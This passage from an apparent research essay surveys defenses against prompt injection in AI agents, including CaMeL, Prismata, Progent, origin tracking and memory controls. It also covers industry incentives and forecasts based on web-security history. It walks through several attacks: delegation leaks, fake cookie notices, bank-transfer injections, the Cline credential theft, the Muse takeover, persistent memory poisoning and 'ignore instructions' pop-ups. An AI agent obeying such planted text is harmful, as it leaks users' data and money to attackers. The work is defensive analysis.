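The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel accounts, and 629 cases that add an attack. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

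*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defense, reports a much larger drop in completed tasks with CaMeL. In its rerun of CaMeL, all 629 attacks failed, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Researchers presenting a rival defense have little reason to tune CaMeL well, though the setup can make a large difference even without bias. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any. They had to add the form of those results to AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions, which don't specify it.

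How much CaMeL lowers the success rate also depends on the model. On 112 professional tasks in another benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but a drop of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop will probably keep shrinking as models get better at planning, but 13 points is still a lot for a company to give up when its competitors leave the protection out.

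Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got a list of job applicants from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated it as data, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the entire request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

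The fix resembles a parameterized query. Each request between agents has a message, which the receiving planner reads, and a separate set of values, which it never reads. The interpreter rejects any message that contains anything derived from a tool's output. In 949 attacks on each of the five models, the average success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix.

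Most of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, the attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded 1.5 percent of the time on Fable 5, compared with 36.1 percent on GPT-4.1. The attacks came from a fixed set, so a strong model's low score is weak evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who adapts. For current models, the main benefit of CaMeL is its guarantee, which a benchmark they already pass can't measure.

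Adaptive attacks on defenses outside the model are still rare. *Adaptive Evaluation* describes one on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Progent reduced attack success on a small open model from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. The researchers then disguised the attacks as routine, approved steps, hoping to fool the language model that writes Progent's rules, but attack success fell further, to 2.6 percent. The disguise may have made the agent less likely to follow the attacks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but they call this a single small test. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent.

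CaMeL does not try to prevent harm from text alone, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. The CaMeL paper also shows that the system can leak information indirectly. If a program stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, anyone who can see whether it stopped learns something about the value. CaMeL also trusts everything in the user's request, so its labels are wrong from the start if an attacker tricks the user into pasting hostile text there.

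Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, CaMeL requests the user's approval, and people who see too many of these requests start approving everything. Willison wrote that he still had trouble thinking through such rules after two decades of work on application security. He hoped for a version with good defaults, which are also what made CSRF protection common.

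### Agents that click

CaMeL's policies depend on tools with clear meanings, such as `send_email`. An agent that works through a website or a computer screen mostly clicks and types, and the same click can make a purchase or delete an account, depending on what is under the cursor. Such an agent also usually looks at the screen before each step, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program in advance with steps for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo, and about half of each program was fallbacks that never ran.

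The defense reportedly kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. That figure covers 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense, and a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28 percent of the tasks.

An attacker can't add steps to such a program but can influence which of its branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Nearly every plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the ad, which took it to the attacker's site. As in clickjacking, the click was intentional but landed on something else. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but neither reliably stopped the attacks.

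*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that lets the agent keep looking at pages. It calls an injection on an otherwise legitimate website "cross-site prompting", after cross-site scripting. In its example, which is much like the kettle attack, a planted review on a shopping site makes an agent post the customer's credit card details in a reply.

To decide what the agent may do, Prismata has to understand the page, but reading the page exposes Prismata itself to the attack. It gets around this by showing a language model only small parts of the page at a time. A page is a tree in which sections contain boxes and boxes contain buttons. Prismata processes it in three ways:

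- For each button, link or form field, it takes only the chain of elements leading there from the top of the page, and asks the model whether the user's task requires that control. A review elsewhere on the page can't affect the answer.
- It works down from the top and labels each part by who supplied it: the site, its users, outside sellers, or companies such as advertisers. It fixes each label before looking further down, and nothing inside a part can be more trusted than the part itself. A heading such as "Reviews" therefore marks the text below as users' content before the model reads any of it.
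- Ordinary code then hides whatever the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted content read-only, and rejects clicks on anything off limits.

The kettle buyer's agent could read the reviews but not reply to them, and the button for changing the password would not work.

This protection is weakest when the attacker's text lies on the chain to a button and no heading or similar clue comes before it. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases in 5,664 pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2 percent of the pieces were on the chain to something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 pieces, about 0.1 percent, also had no earlier clue. Language models did the classifying, so these counts are approximate.

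In the main test, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini used WebArena, a set of realistic websites that includes a shop and a forum. The researchers added three types of pop-up, which offered a shortcut, said the task was finished, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the pop-up's malicious content.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | With Prismata |
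|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

On average, Prismata reduced attack success from 85.5 to 0.7 percent and raised task completion under attack from 4.5 to 23.0 percent. Attacks adapted to Prismata also failed in a smaller test with 20 tasks. Without an attack, Prismata lowered task completion by only about 3 percentage points, but the agent failed most tasks even without the defense, so the loss could be different for a more capable agent. Prismata raised the cost of running the agent by about 47 percent, after savings from reusing labels on similar pages.

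Prismata is less rigid than Trusted Types, because its code enforces labels that a language model chose. When Villa and colleagues compared six models with a security expert on 20 pages, the expert agreed with at least 93 percent of what each model allowed, so a model could still occasionally allow something dangerous. Prismata also assumes that the website already has good defenses against XSS, and it doesn't try to stop fake reviews that merely persuade the agent to prefer a worse product.

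### Limits on sites and memory

The same-origin policy keeps one site's page from reading another's, but an agent in a browser can read both and carry information between them. Trail of Bits showed several ways to exploit this. In one, a web page made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, much like the login CSRF attacks that Barth and colleagues described in 2008. In another, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarize their page, the agent sent the attacker contact names or parts of other messages.

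A quick remedy would be to give the agent a separate browser without the user's cookies. The agent could then do little harm, but it also couldn't use any of the user's accounts unless the user logged in again. For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes keeping a list of the origins whose content the agent has read during a conversation:

- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
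- If it has one origin, the agent may send requests only there.
- If it has several, the agent may send none, because no one can tell which of them influenced its output.

Ordinary code could enforce this without judging any text, but an agent that compared kettles at two stores could not then order from either. Trail of Bits would treat a web search as content from many origins, so a search would also have to be the agent's last request.

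The rule would also miss some attacks. The kettle review is on the store's own site, so an agent that had read only that site could still follow the review and place an order there. Peter Watkins described the same weakness in 2001, using the example of a malicious email that attacks the webmail site displaying it. Villa and colleagues therefore consider controls on whole sites too coarse, and their own controls distinguish between parts of a page.

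An injection can also outlast the conversation in which the agent read it, since many agents keep notes about the user or save files for later. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares an injection saved this way to stored XSS, because the attacker doesn't have to be present when it takes effect.

The researchers tested this in 486 cases involving shopping, travel and finance, with five models. In each case, an agent received hostile content and could save data from it. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the saved data, and gave the agent an ordinary request in a new session. The attack worked from start to finish in 41.9 percent of cases on average. It succeeded 74 percent of the time when it aimed to plant false facts, 36 percent when it aimed to change the agent's actions, and 7 percent when it aimed to change the agent's preferences.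 The models did not include the most resistant ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results are better evidence of the danger of saved data than of how vulnerable today's leading agents are.

Labels could help here only if they last as long as the data. If an agent saves a note based on a stranger's review and later loads it as its own memory, it gives the review more authority than the stranger had. Xie and colleagues conclude that, besides filtering what an agent reads, developers need to control what may enter its memory and how what is stored can influence later work.

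### When the task depends on the text

The customer asked for a well-reviewed kettle, so the reviews have to influence the purchase. No boundary can remove that influence without making the request impossible to fulfill. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls abuse of this influence judgment manipulation and points out that it works even if the agent never mistakes data for a command. An ideal agent would choose based only on what the reviews reveal about the kettles, but no parser can separate that information from everything else in the reviews. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise predicts that separating instructions from data won't be enough on its own, since hostile data can still end up in the details of a legitimate action.

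In other tasks, the agent learns what steps to take from the text it reads. In one test from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the agent has to ask a colleague how to change a computer's default text editor and then make the change. Some tasks in common benchmarks require decisions based on untrusted content that the agent can't verify, and the paper concludes that no agent can complete these with a safety guarantee.

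*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* turns this into a formal argument. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The sender could be an honest employee with a real approval or an attacker who made it up. If the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p*. It then pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1, however well the agent is trained.

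The proof assumes that the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and the paper acknowledges that this depends on what the agent can check. A digital signature or a record in the company's approval system would let the agent distinguish them. But the paper argues that attackers can invent endless kinds of claims, while each check covers only some of them.

Its experiments are weaker evidence against separation than its proof. An attacking model that could revise its emails made an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send unauthorized messages in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, mostly by including a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real. A system with labels would mark the entire email as external, so it could stop this trick, but it still couldn't determine whether the department head had approved a refund.

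Two other proofs from 2026 place even fewer limits on defenses outside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* calculates how accurately anyone could tell from a model's internal state whether text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *TV*), where *TV* measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The error is zero only if the two kinds never overlap. But the theorem assumes the model itself authorizes actions, and the paper expressly excludes systems in which outside software does so, as in CaMeL.

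*The Defense Trilemma* shows that a filter must lose information if it makes every unsafe input safe and leaves safe inputs unchanged. If the filter turns an unsafe input *u* into a safe input *s*, then *u* and *s* both come out as *s*, and nobody can tell from the output which one went in. CaMeL deliberately discards information when it reduces a page of reviews to a number from 1 to 5. This loss matters only if the task needs more from the reviews than that number.

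The main reply to the pessimists is that many tasks don't need a general-purpose agent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities who recommend designs that prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Drawing on a year of running a commercial browser agent, Vardanyan (2025) argues in *Building Browser Agents* that specialized tools with limits set in code are the only safe way to give agents access to important accounts. He founded the company that makes the agent, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but accepting it also means giving up the general-purpose assistant that larger companies advertise. Even *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* accepts that separation is justified for simple uses.

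The protection a boundary gives the kettle buyer therefore depends on her request. If she asks the agent to reorder the same kettle from the same store for under $50, software can lock in the product, seller, price limit and address before the agent reads anything. If she asks for the best-reviewed kettle, software can still lock in the price limit and address, so the worst likely result is that she gets a bad kettle. If she asks the agent to follow whatever refund steps a seller's email gives, the seller chooses the steps, and software can only restrict which ones the agent may carry out.

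## Who can deploy defenses for AI agents, and their incentives

The companies that run the most popular AI agents can update the defenses for all their customers at once, which nobody could do for the web. But they earn money by giving agents access to inboxes and payment cards, and every restriction makes the product less useful. Their updates also don't reach the many agents that banks, software teams and hobbyists run for themselves.

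### Central updates

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, where Muse can work unattended. Meta's engineers assumed that the agent might be under attack, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Muse runs in a closed-off part of the machine and never receives real passwords. A separate program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, controls its contact with the outside world. Other models check for prompt injections.

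Meta makes the model, the agent and the machine it runs on, so it can add prompt injection defenses without waiting for anyone else to change their code. Google was in a similar position when it nearly eliminated XSS from its own applications.

OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, also run on cloud computers that the company controls. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. It started with GPT-6.1 Terra and released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol later that month. An AI company can therefore replace the model behind its agents within weeks, whereas Trusted Types took more than five years to spread from the first major browser to the last.

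But a company can also make its agents less secure this way. OpenAI wanted to cut costs, and cheaper models are sometimes easier to hijack. In the figures Cross reported, GPT-6 Sol was much easier to hijack than GPT-6 Astra. Meta has the same incentive. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company would distill its largest models into much smaller ones for personal agents, and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Browser makers never had much reason to replace the code that enforced a security rule with cheaper, less reliable code.

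### Agents outside the companies' control

Meta also released two open-weight models in 2026, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, and it can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

Connectors, which link an agent to services such as email, are harder to control than the agent itself. Meta built the first connectors for Muse with the companies that run those services. But Muse can also write its own connector for any other service with an API, and Meta can't review that code before a customer's agent writes it.

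Other software on the user's computer can also exploit an agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the browser. The agent runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attack was closer to CSRF, and it wasn't a prompt injection because the attacker didn't have to get the model to follow malicious instructions. Training the model would not have prevented it.

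The largest group may be the custom assistants that businesses build on someone else's model. Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has one that answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain how an attacker could have misused it:

1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and puts an injection in the description of the transfer.
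2. The customer asks the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The assistant reads the description along with the rest and follows it, showing the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, but their general point doesn't depend on trusting the company's product. The model's maker can train it to resist injections, but only the bank knows that strangers write the descriptions of incoming transfers. Every business with such an assistant has to identify the untrusted text in its own data.

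Developers who run coding agents have similar work to do. Willison (2026) passed on advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. The advice is good, but it protects only the developers who follow it, just as CERT's request in 2000 that every site recode its pages protected only the sites that did so.

Custom agents have one advantage over old websites because many of them use a hosted model, so a developer can benefit from better training by switching to a newer version. The switch can take one line of code, though a careful business will want to test whether its assistant still works.

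### What the standards bodies have published

Most official texts on prompt injection are advisory. OWASP has ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language model applications since 2023, and its separate list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with attackers hijacking an agent's goals. OWASP recommends measures such as minimal permissions and human approval for risky actions, but developers don't have to follow them.

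The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a classification of attacks on AI in 2025 that covers direct and indirect prompt injection and possible mitigations. The classification gives engineers a common vocabulary, but it doesn't define a protection that products could be tested for. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on how to secure agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. A foundation within the Linux Foundation has overseen it since December 2025. The protocol's 2025 specification contains some enforceable rules. For example, a tool's server must reject an access token issued for a different service, which prevents one kind of confused-deputy attack. For prompt injection, the specification only recommends that a person be able to refuse a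 tool call, and its maintainers concede that the protocol can't enforce its security principles by itself.

The two organizations behind the web's standards have begun related work. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, formed in 2025, is designing digital signatures that would let a website verify who operates a bot or agent. A W3C community group is drafting WebMCP, which would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. The group discusses prompt injection as a risk, but its draft is not a W3C standard.

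The enforceable parts of these texts are mostly about identifying who is connecting to a service. That would not help the kettle buyer, because her own agent places the order with valid credentials. None of the texts requires an agent to track which content came from a stranger and restrict its actions accordingly, as CaMeL does.

Large companies don't have to wait for such a standard, as Microsoft showed with X-Frame-Options. A standard matters more when an agent uses another company's tools, because the tool has to label strangers' text in a format the agent can recognize.

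### Selling access

An agent is of limited use as an assistant if it can't open the user's email or spend money, so companies compete by offering more access. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the customer connects. OpenAI introduced them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month and to customers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

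Muse has grown even faster. Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and their average purchase was over $200. If 2.5 million people each made one such purchase, customers have spent about $500 million through Muse. Meta wants billions of people to use it.

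Exposure grew much more slowly on the web than it has with AI agents, so web developers had years to fix XSS before it could do much damage. Customers connected Muse, by contrast, to their email and payment accounts within weeks of its release.

Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the purchases it helps make. Each time Muse asks for confirmation, the customer may abandon the purchase, so Meta has a financial reason to make it ask less often. Meta would also lose customers after a successful injection, but that attack may never happen, while the sales lost to confirmation requests are immediate and easy to measure.

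There is some evidence that vendors choose usefulness over security when the two conflict. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report every day on injection flaws in AI tools, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In many cases the vendor had not fixed the flaw within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed. Willison thought that fixing most of these flaws would have made the tools much less useful. For example, a coding agent that can reach any internet address can download whatever a job requires, but an attacker can also use it to send out secrets.

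Competition also puts pressure on launch schedules. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports a conventional security flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. Meta fixed it just before launch, but the late repair suggests that the schedule left little room for further testing.

### Rewards, delays and liability

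Companies also have several incentives to deploy defenses. The most concrete is bounties, which give a company a direct financial reason to make injections rare. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single Muse user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws of any kind.

The program has already turned up problems. In September an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Meta responded by strengthening its safety warning. A warning is quick to deploy, but it leaves part of the work of staying safe to the customer, as CERT's advice to web users did in 2000.

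OpenAI has been willing to delay a model over safety concerns, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But less than a day later, it unveiled its always-on Dots agents, which run on the existing GPT-6 Astra (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). The delay kept a less trustworthy model away from customers, but it didn't slow the spread of agents with access to their accounts.

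Liability is still a weak incentive. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software and are due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. A consumer won't have to prove that the company was negligent, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal files, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, which are the most likely results of hijacking a shopping or email agent.

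Insurers could charge companies more for insecure agents, as they charge more to insure a building without sprinklers. Since January 2026, standard wording for US business policies has also let them exclude claims that arise from generative AI. A business without this coverage has to pay for such damage itself, which may make it more careful, but it also loses an insurer that would have inspected its defenses.

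Companies can also limit what customers expect of them. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." OpenAI has admitted something similar.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google researchers gathered the broadest evidence about real attacks by searching Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore instructions. Many of the matches were harmless articles about the topic. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage looked out of place, and people checked the results.

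Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A few tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but they were crude and looked like experiments. The researchers found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

The number of malicious injections Google found rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count. Its search would have missed any attacker who avoided the usual phrases. It also left out most social media and couldn't include private email, where an attacker can choose the victim. The search therefore shows that crude attacks are becoming more common, but not that skilled ones are rare.

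Later findings suggest that criminals have become more serious. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes closed forums where criminals develop and advertise injection tools. Some of the advertised methods hide injections in calendar invitations or online ads. Prices start at about $150 a month, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works, and Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, but continued advertising suggests that some people are interested in buying.

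One incident reached thousands of computers and shows how slowly a vendor can respond. The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could hijack this agent with an instruction in a report's title, then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

By Khan's account, he reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, followed up several times without an answer, and published his findings on February 9. Cline's developers then removed the vulnerable agent within an hour. The repair was easy, but they made it only after the flaw was public, 39 days after the report. They also failed to revoke one of the exposed credentials. On February 17, someone used it to publish a version of Cline that installed another AI agent without asking the user. This version was downloaded about 4,000 times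 before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. The added agent was not malware, but the attacker could have installed malware just as easily.

Meta seems to have responded faster. In November 2026 the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take over Muse. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) explains that NebuSec's researchers combined three flaws, starting with one in the browser that Muse uses to turn web pages into PDFs. They copied the test user's conversations and saved memories to their own server without triggering an approval request, and could also change this data. Finally, they reached the password store for connected accounts.

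According to NebuSec, the attack affected no real users, and Meta fixed every flaw before NebuSec published its findings on November 20, 73 days after Muse launched. Meta had not publicly confirmed this account when KIberblick reported it. If the account is correct and NebuSec found the flaws in the released product, the repairs took at most 73 days. The attack relied at least partly on ordinary software flaws, which are easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow text.

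### Comparison with the events that moved browser makers

NebuSec's demonstration was at least as alarming as the 2008 game that turned on visitors' webcams and helped persuade browser makers to stop clickjacking. AI companies have seen many such demonstrations and responded to some within weeks. But they usually close only the route the researchers used, whereas browser makers could stop the usual form of clickjacking with one simple header.

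No prompt injection incident yet compares with the MySpace worm, which spread to more than a million accounts in under a day. The altered version of Cline reached far fewer people and didn't spread from victim to victim. OpenAI's testers have seen injections copy themselves between agents in simulations, so a worm is possible, but the incidents so far have not put the same kind of pressure on the industry as the MySpace worm did.

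After a large attack, companies would probably be quicker to deploy the defenses they already know how to build. That same day, Meta or OpenAI could start requiring customers to confirm every payment, and customers who had just read about stolen money would be more willing to do so. The attack would help less with problems that still lack a good solution, such as letting an agent use reviews without letting a reviewer mislead it.

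### Where agents have an advantage over the web

The large companies' own agents will probably get new defenses faster than websites did. A few companies control everything from the model to the virtual machine, pay outsiders well for vulnerability reports, and can install fixes without the customer's help. The time from the first platform defense to support from all the leading vendors could therefore be short.

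Custom agents lack most of these advantages. The business that builds one has to decide which text to trust, which actions to allow and who will maintain the rules, and small organizations on the web have rarely done comparable work without help. The best precedent is CSRF, which became uncommon after frameworks such as Rails and Django protected forms by default. Many developers build agents with ready-made toolkits, whose makers could similarly have them track untrusted text by default. But a CSRF token is invisible to the user and doesn't stop the site from doing anything its owner wants. A toolkit that blocked payments whenever an agent had read a stranger's text would break many products built with it, so developers would have a strong reason to switch the protection off.

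## Forecasts from the web record

If defenses against prompt injection took as long as defenses against earlier web attacks, the first platform defense would fall between March 2023 and 2037, depending on which attack is used for comparison. Wide deployment would come between 2036 and some time after 2049. Clickjacking accounts for most of the spread in the dates for the first defense, because it was an unusually easy problem.

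### Adding the web's lags to September 2022

The table starts from September 2022, when prompt injection got its common name, and adds each attack's lag, counted from when that attack was named. The lag in years is in parentheses. Nobody has published the resulting dates as forecasts.

| Milestone | As slow as XSS | As slow as CSRF | As slow as clickjacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First platform defense, in a framework or a browser | May 2031 (8.7) | March 2029 (6.5) | March 2023 (0.5) |
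| First browser defense still in use | 2033 (about 11, CSP) | 2037 (about 15, `SameSite`) | March 2023 (0.5) |
| Support in all major browsers | May 2039 (16.7) | June 2044 (21.8) | September 2024 (2.0) |
| Wide deployment | After February 2049 (over 26.4) | February 2039 (16.4) | 2036 if changes to cookies count (about 14), otherwise after June 2040 (over 17.8) |

The first two rows differ because web frameworks protected sites against XSS and CSRF years before browsers did. A toolkit for building AI agents corresponds to a framework, and the model or agent product corresponds to a browser.

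March 2023 has passed, so prompt injection can't be as quick as clickjacking was. At the outset, a fourth case of the same kind had a one in four chance of falling in each of four ranges: less than 0.5 years, 0.5 to 6.5 years, 6.5 to 8.7 years, and longer. The first range is now impossible, and more than half of the second has gone by. The chance that the first platform defense comes after March 2029 is therefore at least two in three, and the chance that it comes after May 2031 is between one in three and one in two.

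These odds assume that no company has shipped such a defense yet, which is debatable. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of OpenAI's indirect prompt injection attacks. If that counts, the first platform defense came four years after prompt injection was named, sooner than for XSS or CSRF. But no company has shipped one yet if the defense must be a rule that holds however often an attacker tries, as X-Frame-Options does.

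Clickjacking is no longer the one fast case if it is dated from Jesse Ruderman's report in June 2002. The matching start for prompt injection is Jon Cefalu's private report in May 2022. If prompt injection follows clickjacking's timeline from there, the first platform defense would arrive in February 2029, support from every major vendor in August 2030, and wide deployment in about 2042. The timelines for XSS and CSRF, also counted from first notice, would put the first platform defense in February 2031 and about 2033, so the three dates for that defense fall within about four years of each other.

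The date clickjacking was named is probably the fairer starting point, because prompt injection was never neglected for years, as clickjacking was after Ruderman's report. But the date of that report shows that the six months cover only the time browser makers took once they had decided to act.

### Protection at the same age

In December 2026, the term "prompt injection" was four years and three months old. The term "XSS" was that old in April 2004, when developers were still escaping text by hand. The MySpace worm came 18 months later, and Django began escaping text by default four years later.

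CSRF reached the same age in September 2005. Peter Watkins had already published the token defense that eventually brought the attack under control, but Rails did not add tokens by default until December 2007. Clickjacking reached that age in December 2012. By then, every major browser had supported X-Frame-Options for more than two years, but only about 5 percent of the top 20,000 sites sent the header.

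Prompt injection has had far more attention than CSRF had at the same age. Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection was still first in August on OWASP's list for language model applications.

Web developers in 2004 and 2005 could already protect a site well against XSS by escaping every piece of text, and against CSRF by putting a token in every form. The 8.7 and 6.5 years were mostly the time it took to make these known fixes automatic. General-purpose agents have no such fix for prompt injection, so their wait could also include the time needed to find one. XSS and CSRF were already past that stage at the same age.

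Agents with a fixed task are easier to defend because CaMeL and similar designs can stop planted text from adding actions to their plans. Defenses for these agents are roughly where CSRF defenses were when Watkins published his post. If toolkit makers took as long to adopt CaMeL's idea, published in 2025, as Rails took to adopt tokens, they would turn it on by default in late 2031.

### A forecast from elapsed time alone

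Another method ignores the web and uses only the age of the problem. If something has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). With *T* = 4.25:

- The odds are even that prompt injection remains unsolved in March 2031, after another 4.25 years.
- There is a 50 percent chance that it ends between May 2028 and September 2039, which is after one third of its present age but before three times its present age.
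- The chance that it lasts ten more years is 4.25/14.25, or about 30 percent.

The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the rule. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2000 paper by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes Gott's account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott gave the wall a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

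A second paper on the subject, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), showed that the rule holds only if the forecaster, before looking at the age, thinks the probability of a total duration *T* falls in proportion to 1/*T*². This amounts to having no idea whether the thing lasts for days or centuries. Caves therefore recommends the rule only where nobody can identify a natural time scale. To illustrate this, he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favor, that each of the six oldest would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

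Prompt injection does have some time scales. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and the web's defenses took years to spread. So the rule is more useful for checking other forecasts than for making one.

The rule would have been fairly accurate for the web's early milestones. Anyone who applied it to XSS or CSRF 4.25 years after the attack was named would have expected the first platform defense 8.5 years after the naming. The actual lags were 8.7 years for XSS and 6.5 for CSRF. The rule would have underestimated the wait for support in all major browsers, giving about a one in four chance of a wait as long as the actual one for XSS and a one in five chance for CSRF.

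### Adversarial examples, spam and memory errors

XSS, CSRF and clickjacking are famous, and engineers eventually found good defenses for all three. A sample chosen this way leaves out problems that stayed unsolved, so it probably underestimates how long defenses take. The same few browser makers also dealt with all three problems, so the cases provide less evidence than three independent ones would.

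These web vulnerabilities resemble prompt injection. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern form of XSS and SQL injection, since in each case untrusted input changes what an application does. But the paper also cites research in which attacks on browser agents rely on the meaning of a page's text rather than its syntax, and the web's fixes all depended on syntax or on where a request came from. We can test how much the choice of cases matters by looking at three other kinds of problem.

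**Adversarial examples.** In 2013, researchers showed that an image classifier can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In the usual test, the attacker alters pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. By 2017 researchers had developed the main defense, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures.

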